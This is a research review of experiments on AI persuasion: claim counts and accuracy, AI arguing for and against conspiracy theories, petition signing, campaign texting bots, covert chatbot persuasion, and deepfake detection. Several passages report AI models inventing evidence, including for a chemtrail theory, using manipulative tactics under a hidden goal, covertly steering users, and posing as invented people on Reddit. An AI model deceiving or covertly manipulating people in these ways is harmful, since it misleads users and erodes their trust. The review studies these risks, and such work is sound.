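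A close fit across 13 averages is limited evidence, and claim density does not explain one of the experiment's results well. The debaters' 54% increase amounted to 1.6 claims, so they must have gone from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. Yet they tied with an AI that made about 12. They may have chosen their claims better, or having to write so briefly may have made the AI less persuasive in ways besides reducing the number of facts it could include.

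The restriction also changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Long, fast replies may leave listeners less time to think of objections. But opinions formed with little thought usually fade sooner, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'. All this evidence concerns opinions, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that information did not drive behaviour in the same way.

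### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check the 466,769 claims in their 2025 experiments. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. On a sample of the claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

Accuracy fell when persuasion rose. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The post-training that made this version more persuasive than its predecessor also lowered its accuracy by about 13 percentage points. The reward model lowered the downloadable models' accuracy by 2 points. Training those models to imitate successful conversations did not make them more persuasive, but it raised their accuracy by 5 points.

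The researchers also estimated that a campaign combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. The AI would make about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

The false claims may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also gave no extra advantage once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracies may occur because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

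If so, better models could be both persuasive and accurate. Among the downloadable models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate.

Listeners in that study hardly penalised inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims (R² of 0.75 compared with 0.89), whereas it should have predicted persuasion better if listeners had discounted the false ones. This may be partly because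 few people can check a dozen or more statistics during a 14-minute chat.

### Why more claims might persuade more

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the link between claims and persuasion, all consistent with their data. The simplest is that each claim adds a little to the persuasive effect, as a separate piece of evidence would.

Another possible explanation is that most claims don't persuade a given listener, but a longer list is more likely to include one that answers their particular doubt. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of doing so, 12 claims would persuade 46% of listeners and 37 claims would persuade 85%. Roughly tripling the number of claims would less than double the number of people persuaded, which fits the diminishing returns in the data.

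The last explanation is that listeners who don't follow the details may assume that a case backed by so many facts must be strong.

In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and an AI then argued against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the standard version, but by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, so the content of the replies mattered.

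In another version, the researchers asked the AI to be brief. It wrote half as many words and made 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, but belief still fell by 13.8 points. If each claim were worth 0.3 points, as in the 2025 experiments, making eight fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.5 points. After adjusting for initial belief, the researchers estimated that the effect was 2.7 points larger, with a plausible range from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. This counts against the ideas that every claim adds the same amount and that quantity acts as a signal. It fits the idea that persuasion depends on finding the right claim, especially since this AI knew each person's reasons and could answer them directly. A single tailored message also achieved about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

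The evidence is not strong, however. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points. Debunking a conspiracy theory may also differ from arguing about policy, because one decisive fact can undermine the theory, whereas a view about taxes usually rests on several reasons. If persuasion depended only on finding the right claim, knowing a participant's reasons in advance should have helped the AI more than it did in the 2025 experiments, unless participants revealed those reasons in conversation anyway.

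An experiment could separate the explanations by independently varying the number of claims and how they are chosen. One group of listeners would get five relevant claims picked at random, a second would get twenty, a third would get five that answer doubts they had stated, and a fourth would get five of that kind plus fifteen weak or irrelevant ones. If persuasion depends on finding the right claim, five well-chosen claims should work about as well as twenty random ones, and the fifteen extra claims should add nothing. If quantity works as a signal, the extra claims should help. If every claim adds a little, twenty relevant claims should persuade more than any five.

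## Does the truth have an advantage when AI argues?

Listeners' own judgment gives the truth little advantage. When researchers had AI systems argue for and against conspiracy theories, most of them false, belief rose about as far as it fell. The truth had a much larger advantage when the researchers told the AI systems to use only accurate claims, or when a second conversation corrected the first.

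In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) set out two opposing expectations. The hopeful one is based on the idea that true claims have more and better evidence behind them. For example, rock samples and later photographs of the landing sites are stronger evidence for the moon landings than odd-looking shadows are for the claim that they were staged. If AI lets both sides produce as many arguments as they like with almost no effort, the side with better evidence should win more often.

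The other expectation is that a persuader who is free to invent evidence can make up whatever laboratory report or whistleblower would sound best, while an honest opponent has to work with what exists. The hopeful argument therefore depends on listeners telling real evidence from invented evidence, and in the policy conversations described earlier they mostly failed to notice false claims.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

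The first well-known result supported the view that the truth has an advantage. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo talk with American participants for about eight minutes and argue against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers followed up with participants from the first experiment after ten days and two months, and found no sign that the effect had faded. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

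Those figures come from the original paper, which has since needed a correction. In June 2026 the journal Science published *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. In the main analyses, which now cover 2,044 people, belief still falls by about 20% and stays down for two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

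Other studies extended this finding to new subjects. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a similar effect on conspiracy theories about health. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, reduced belief in election fraud among Republicans, and belief fell most among those who had held it most strongly.

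Old conspiracy theories are a favourable test, because the model's training text contains years of rebuttals. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (August 2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues tried the method within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. After each event, belief fell by about 7 points more than in a control group, roughly half the effect in the 2024 paper. A written list of facts reduced belief much less. In the Trump experiment, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts and more on urging caution about what nobody yet knew.

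If the hopeful argument is right, the effect should be smaller when evidence is scarce. But more was known about Kirk's killer, and the effect in that case was hardly larger, so the amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence on durability is weaker than in the 2024 paper, because the follow-ups asked about later events instead of the original ones. Two months after the first experiment, when a second gunman had been found near Trump, participants who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about that gunman. A month after the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan. General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower, but this difference shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for which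 participants had returned for the follow-up.

### The same conversation in reverse

An AI that debunks a conspiracy theory may succeed because it is right or only because it is persuasive. To find out which, Costello and colleagues also had AI argue for conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale, and an AI argued either for or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The experiments had no control group, because unrelated conversations had barely changed belief in earlier studies, so the figures are changes in belief from before the conversation to after it.

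The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the researchers allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference in size that chance could easily explain. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, and its safeguards made almost no difference. The model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it.

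One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, and the participant's confidence rose from 49% to 99%.

The model made false claims more often when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one. Without safeguards, 26.5% of the checkable claims it made for its side were false when it was promoting, compared with 11.8% when it was debunking. For the ordinary model, the figures were 22.8% and 4.5%. If listeners had been good at spotting falsehoods, this should have reduced the promoting AI's effect.

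One difference that doesn't show in the averages seems to favour the truth. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. A shift that large would then be some evidence that the AI was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. But part of the gap may come from the scale. Participants began at 55 on average, so more of them probably had room to fall by 40 points (starting at 40 or above) than to rise by 40 (starting at 60 or below).

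Participants also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the debunking AI), said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial and no more biased. Their trust in AI in general rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind. The researchers suggest that the debunking AI has to challenge a theory the participant finds partly credible, while the misleading AI confirms the participant's suspicions.

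People who initially trusted AI more changed their minds more, both when it misled them and when it corrected them. Distrust would therefore protect people from a misleading AI, but would also make them harder to correct. Political views and age had no reliable link to how much people changed their minds, and education had only a small one.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same question on more ordinary facts than conspiracy theories. This is the study with cash incentives that first appeared under Schoenegger's name. It gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some people worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who was randomly assigned, with equal chances, to argue for the right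 or wrong answer on each question. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money for convincing them. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3.

The table shows the percentage of answers that were right. The last column averages the two kinds of persuasion.

| Persuader | Quiz takers alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer | Average with persuader |
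|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 68.8 |
| Human | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 | 70.7 |

People who can tell good arguments from bad ones should score higher with a persuader who is right half the time than they would alone. On average, the quiz takers didn't. Human persuaders helped about as much as they harmed, and people who talked to DeepSeek scored lower than they would have alone. Liu and colleagues point out that the quiz takers already knew most of the answers, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise. That may explain some of the losses, but three in ten answers were wrong to begin with, which still left plenty of room for improvement.

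The quiz takers did learn something about the source. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers hardly changed. After people confidently kept a correct answer that Claude had argued against, they went along with Claude 61% of the time, down from 73%. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. But listeners can catch a persuader this way only if they already know some of the answers, and people usually consult an AI about things they don't know.

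### Telling the model to be truthful

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues changed only the instructions. GPT-4o was no longer allowed to invent evidence and had to use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Debunking lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. Promotion raised belief by only 4.6 points, about a third of the rise in the first experiment. The share of false claims in promotion dropped to 5.9%.

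Part of the change came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as that of the ordinary GPT-4o.

This partly reconciles the two expectations. True claims seem to have better evidence behind them, but the advantage appears only when the persuader has to use real evidence, and even then it is modest. In conversations where the model was willing to argue either way, debunking was ahead by 3.1 points, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero. The researchers treat the whole third experiment as exploratory.

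Accurate claims can still mislead if the AI selects them one-sidedly, and a fact-checker who looks at one sentence at a time will find nothing wrong. In the first two experiments, among conversations where the AI promoted a belief, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points. An instruction to be truthful would have to cover the overall impression as well as each statement, and the overall impression is much harder to specify and check.

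The fourth experiment tested four of the most advanced models then available, with their developers' normal safeguards and with permission to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers told the model to promote a theory.

| Model | Conversations where it tried | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
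| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations and refused in another 16%, so people who talked to it ended up believing the theory less. A developer can therefore build into a model the same advantage for the truth that the researchers had created with an instruction. The other three developers had not done so. Among their models, Claude persuaded people most and made the smallest share of false claims, so more false claims did not mean more persuasion, though the models differ in many other ways.

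An instruction to be truthful only protects people if whoever controls the model wants it to. A propagandist would leave it out and choose a model that doesn't refuse. The protection matters more in everyday use, when nobody has told the chatbot to mislead. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, written for the American broadcaster NPR, Huo (2026) asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

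A model also needs accurate information to be truthful. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, about a week after the killing, Gemini's replies to participants included the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered. Some conspiracies are real, so a model that argues against all of them will sometimes mislead people.

### What people would post

In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. The truth had a large advantage on this measure. After debunking, the proportion of participants who would share a post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one against it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok had promoted the theory, the proportion who would share a post in favour rose by less than 9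 points, and neither rise was statistically significant. With Gemini, the rise was about 4 points.

Differences in belief can't explain this gap, which was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's side. The researchers think that people are more careful about what they say in public, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. But the posts were imaginary, so nobody risked real embarrassment. If the pattern holds outside the experiment, false beliefs from AI conversations would spread less easily than corrections.

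### Corrections and opponents

The researchers then corrected everyone the AI had tried to convince of a theory. They told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which could see the whole earlier conversation, rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the AI conversation. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to a debunking AI went through the same procedure, and their belief stayed down.

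The conditions for correction were close to ideal. It came within minutes, the correcting AI had access to exactly what the first one had said, and nobody defended the theory. Participants also learned that they had probably been deceived, which may have lowered their belief even without the rebuttals. The effects of debunking lasted two months, but the experiments don't show whether a false belief would last that long without correction, because the researchers could not ethically leave people misled.

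Arguing the other side is different from correcting false claims. The similar average effects in the first two experiments suggest that if two AI systems argued opposite sides and both were free to invent claims, their effects might roughly cancel out. An opponent would help the truth more if it could show the listener which claims were made up. Costello and colleagues suspect that debunking would have the advantage if the two kinds of AI competed online, because it changes what people post much more, but they did not test this.

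In a private chat, there is usually no one arguing the other side, so the listener has to look for opposing arguments. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people put more trust in a chatbot when it was more conversational, even if its answers were badly wrong. Giving them a way to verify the answers helped make them more sceptical.

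## Does AI persuasion change what people do in the real world?

AI can get people to act as well as agree, at least when they can act right after a conversation. In two experiments, it raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 13 and 20 percentage points. For these effects to matter outside an experiment, they have to last long enough, and the AI has to reach people who aren't paid to listen. Reaching them has been the main obstacle so far. Campaign chatbots get few replies, and a chatbot that covertly argued politics with its users for eight weeks barely changed their views.

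### Signing real petitions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues reported two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. Participants chatted for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to get them to sign a petition. The ten petitions were real and included ones on nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of mother pigs. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only participants who completed every step. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

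The AI raised petition signing by 12.8 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Its effects on more demanding actions were smaller. In the first experiment, participants could donate part of a bonus to the organisation, and the AI raised the share they gave by 4.9 points, or about 8 pence. They could also raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The AI added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was not statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

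The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Fifteen and eight data points are too few to rule out a moderate link. But they were enough to show that opinions moved further where participants felt they had learned more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85). Signing showed no such pattern.

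Presenting facts about the issue, which worked best for changing opinions in most earlier experiments, was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping participants plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and leading them from a shared value to a specific promise added 20.6. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies did best, adding 23.7 points. Since even the weakest strategy worked well, having the conversation mattered more than which strategy the model used.

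The researchers also found that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did. Someone who already wants better conditions for pigs may need only a link and a reason to click it now, not more facts about farming. AI could therefore change what people do without changing many minds, and an experiment that measured only opinions would not detect this.

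### Manipulation in policy, finance and health

Akbulut and colleagues also measured actions, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safer fund and a riskier one, or chose between two food supplements. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one option. In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. In another, they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. The control group read information cards, also one-sided.

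Participants could then act on their final choice, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but the researchers revealed this only afterwards. The table shows the percentage of people who did each thing. The rows on switching cover only people who started on the other side.

| Outcome | Information cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
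|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: agreed to donate | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: invested their bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

On policy and finance, the AI changed many more minds than the cards did, but its effect on actions was smaller, and chance could explain the difference in donations. The extra petition signatures also partly resulted from the changed opinions, because participants saw only a petition that matched their final view and the researchers counted only signatures for the AI's side. Each person who switched to that side therefore became a potential signer.

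The AI's weak results on health may be due more to the experiment's design than to the subject. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, and these cards changed more minds than the cards in the other two areas, so the AI looked worse by comparison. Participants also found the AI repetitive and less knowledgeable on health.

The researchers distinguished how often a model manipulates from how well its persuasion works. A second AI model found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of Gemini's replies about policy when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions had similar effects on policy opinions and actions. Compared with the hidden goal alone, the instruction to manipulate made Gemini more effective on one of the four finance measures and led more people to switch supplements.

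Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while blaming other groups and casting doubt on institutions were associated with more. These associations don't show what caused the changes, because a model may appeal to guilt only after someone has started to resist. The AI judge was also unreliable on borderline cases, where it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Still, the results suggest that developers can't estimate a model's influence by counting its manipulative messages.

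The results also varied between countries, so those from Britain and America may be a poor guide to other places. Indian participants were more willing to act on policy and health, even though the experiments strengthened their existing beliefs less, so here too the change in opinion did not predict willingness to act.

### How long an effect has to last

Little of one conversation's effect on opinions remains after a year, and in the donation contest against canvassers, there was no detectable effect on giving after four and a half months. More of the effect on opinions remains over shorter periods. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that 57% of a chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks.

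An effect that fades can still last long enough for some purposes. A signature counts even if the signer loses interest the next day, and the organisation keeps an email address it can use again. A campaign can time its conversations for the last weeks before an election. Fading is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to change public opinion permanently, because they would have to keep bringing people back for more conversations.

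### The cost of reaching voters

Chen, Kalla and colleagues argue that most research on AI persuasion overlooks whether voters would receive the message in the first place. Experiments ensure that people receive it by paying them to take part, while campaigns have to pay for attention through advertising, phone calls and visits. The cost of persuading one voter is roughly the cost of getting one person to take in the message, divided by the share of people it persuades. If it costs $6 to get someone into a conversation and 12% of those people change their minds, each persuaded voter costs $50. Either halving the recruitment cost or doubling the share persuaded would reduce that to $25.

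In the researchers' simulations, AI was cheaper per persuaded voter than traditional campaigning. They still concluded that chatbots were not a much greater threat than existing methods, because a campaign can easily buy more advertisements but would struggle to get millions more people to chat. Newer, more persuasive models would probably lower the cost further, but they don't make it easier to find people willing to chat.

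*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) makes a more general version of this argument. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An advertisement that persuades 1% of a million viewers wins over 10,000 people, while a chatbot that persuades 15% of its 10,000 users wins over 1,500.

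Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study media and misinformation, make a similar argument about AI and elections. In their view, most people pay little attention to politics, rely on sources they already trust, and have loyalties that new messages rarely shift, so a larger supply of persuasive content changes little.

There is some evidence that party loyalty limits AI persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison, in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic policy with ChatGPT. The model was less persuasive when participants had been warned that its training data favoured the other party. By contrast, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found no difference in persuasiveness between chatbots that introduced themselves as human and those that introduced themselves as AI. People seem to resist a source they think is on the other side more than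 they resist a machine. But party loyalty doesn't block persuasion entirely, since chatbots still moved opposing voters by about 2 to 10 points in the American, Canadian and Polish election experiments.

### Campaigns that text voters

In the weeks before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 of them, about 1%, replied. Even if the conversations had won over one in ten of those who replied, Taylor would have gained only about 1,000 votes. She won by a large margin (Deseret News, 2026), and neither outlet reports any measure of the assistant's effect.

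Other campaigns also get few long conversations. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) quotes Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that runs such bots. He says that 5 to 10% of people reply and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By those figures, 0.5 to 2% of the people contacted have a conversation that long. He also says that some people talk to the bots for hours. These are a vendor's own figures, and people who choose to reply may already be interested in the candidate.

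That may not be a disadvantage if AI is good at getting supporters to act. A campaign could use a bot to help them plan when to vote, as the most successful chatbots did with petitions. Campaigns also use the bots to learn what voters care about, which Santalucia describes as listening on a scale that was not possible before. Use of these bots is growing quickly. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. By July 2026, it had reached about half of its target of 100 for the year.

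Campaigns could measure the effect at little cost by texting a random half of the voters on a list, then comparing turnout in the two halves using public voting records. The comparison would have to include everyone who got a text, not just those who replied, because people who reply are probably more likely to vote anyway. With reply rates of around 1%, even a strong effect on the people who talked to the bot would be hard to detect in the whole group.

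### Undisclosed AI accounts

A persuader can avoid low reply rates by joining conversations that people are already having. Hackenburg and colleagues note reports that covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public, but such operations don't publish controlled tests of their results.

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the best-known test of undisclosed AI persuaders without the consent of the people involved. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, they used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts posed as people with invented histories, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used another model to guess the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics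 from their earlier posts.

The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators learned about the experiment only after it had ended, and they told members in April 2025. Users had confided in and argued with AI personas. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish the results.

A draft of the study reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. It measured this using "deltas", the awards that users give to someone who has changed their view. The figure is weak evidence because the study remains unpublished. The human rate came from ordinary commenters rather than a randomly assigned comparison group, and people who post on this forum have already said that they are open to persuasion. A delta is also easy to give and doesn't show whether the person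 later acted differently. The experiment does show that a small team could put AI persuaders into a public debate without the participants knowing.

### Chatbots that people already use

Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. This is the strongest reply to the argument about exposure, because a company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Few users could have missed that, but a company might steer its chatbot more subtly.

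Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this possibility in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with familiar features such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used a chatbot that had no such instruction, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

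On a proposed payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation raised the share of people who sided with the chatbot by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion raised it by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero, although a broader measure of opinion showed a very small effect.

The chatbot found a chance to mention basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks just a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. When the subject came up, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

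Besides being rare, the covert arguments had an estimated effect of only 0.068 standard deviations on people who received them, less than a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36. Fading may explain some of this gap, because many of the covert arguments came weeks before the final survey. But even among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimate was only 0.14. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

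A determined company could do more than the researchers did by training its model to persuade, instead of only instructing it to, or by favouring one political side across many subjects for years. On the other hand, the researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Even a 1-point effect, if real, could decide a close election.

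Everyday conversations about politics are a small share of chatbot use, but they may still involve many people. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At the 0.51% rate, someone who had 200 conversations a year would discuss elections or voting about once. The figures are so compatible with surveys cited in Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, in which 10 to 15% of Americans said they used chatbots to learn about elections.

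These people have asked for the information, so the chatbot doesn't need to find a way to raise the subject, and it can answer at length. The covert experiment provides little evidence of how far a biased answer would move them. An unbiased answer can help them. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave some voters a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide, and others a traditional digital guide, before California's referendums in November 2024. The voters with the chatbot answered in-depth questions about the proposals better.

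## Can people or software tell generated media from real media?

Neither people nor software can reliably tell the best generated media from real recordings by inspection alone. People do somewhat better than guessing in most tests, but their judgments are weak evidence. Software does very well on fakes that resemble the ones it was trained on, but often fails on newer ones.

### What a detection test measures

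In a typical test, people label each picture in a mix of real and generated ones. Their answers depend on their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell real from generated, and their response bias, which is how readily they answer "fake". Someone who calls every picture fake will catch every fake without being able to tell the difference. They will score 50% if half the pictures are fake and 90% if nine in ten are, so an accuracy figure means little without the share of pictures that were fake and how often people answered "fake".

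Researchers separate sensitivity, the ability to tell generated items from real ones, from the general tendency to call items fake. They do this by comparing how often people call generated items fake with how often they call real items fake. If the two rates are equal, people have no sensitivity, however high or low the rates are. A common measure, d′ ("d prime"), converts each rate to a position on a bell curve and subtracts the position for real items from the position for generated ones. A viewer who calls 69% of fakes and 31% of real pictures fake has a d′ of about 1. A more trusting viewer who calls 50% of fakes and 16% of real pictures fake also has a d′ of about 1, so this viewer is equally good at telling them apart but needs more evidence before calling a picture fake.

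Response bias also shifts with the other recordings people hear. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played the same 40 real voices to two groups of 50 listeners. Listeners called 81% of the real voices human when they were mixed with generic computer voices, but only 62% when they were mixed with clones of real people's voices.

### Video of people speaking

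*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) presents the hardest recent test of video, a collection of 271 real clips and 2,420 generated ones. Each real clip shows one person speaking, for example to a webcam or an interviewer. An AI model described each real clip, and seven video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, made clips from the descriptions. Three of the generators also made versions that started from the real clip's first frame. The real and generated clips therefore show similar people in similar rooms. All the clips are silent and last five seconds.

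About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged a sample of DF26 clips along with clips from two collections of older kinds of deepfake. They recognised 76.0% of the real DF26 clips as real and caught 52.6% of the generated ones. They caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the other two collections.

The viewers had some ability to tell fake clips from real ones. They answered "fake" for 52.6% of the fakes and 24.0% of the real clips, which gives a d′ of about 0.8 (zero would mean no ability). The researchers describe 52.6% as near chance, but this slightly understates the viewers' ability because they were reluctant to answer "fake". Someone equally reluctant who couldn't tell the difference would have caught 24% of the fakes, not 50%.

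How often they spotted a fake depended on the generator. They caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, 47.5% of those from Veo 3.1, and 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3, a model anyone can download, made from a real first frame. They called real clips fake at almost the same rate as the LTX 2.3 clips, so on average they could not tell the two apart. LTX 2.3 took about three minutes to make each clip on a single data-centre chip. Each of these percentages comes from only about 100 to 130 answers and could be off by several points.

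In these results, viewers judged real clips to be real 76.0% of the time and generated clips to be real 47.4% of the time. A verdict of "real" is therefore about 1.6 times as likely for a real clip as for a generated one (a likelihood ratio of 1.6). Someone who began with even odds should end up only about 62% sure that the clip is real. For LTX 2.3's image-based clips, the ratio is about 1.0, so a verdict of "real" is worthless as evidence. A verdict of "fake" is slightly better evidence, with a ratio of 2.2 in favour of the clip being generated.

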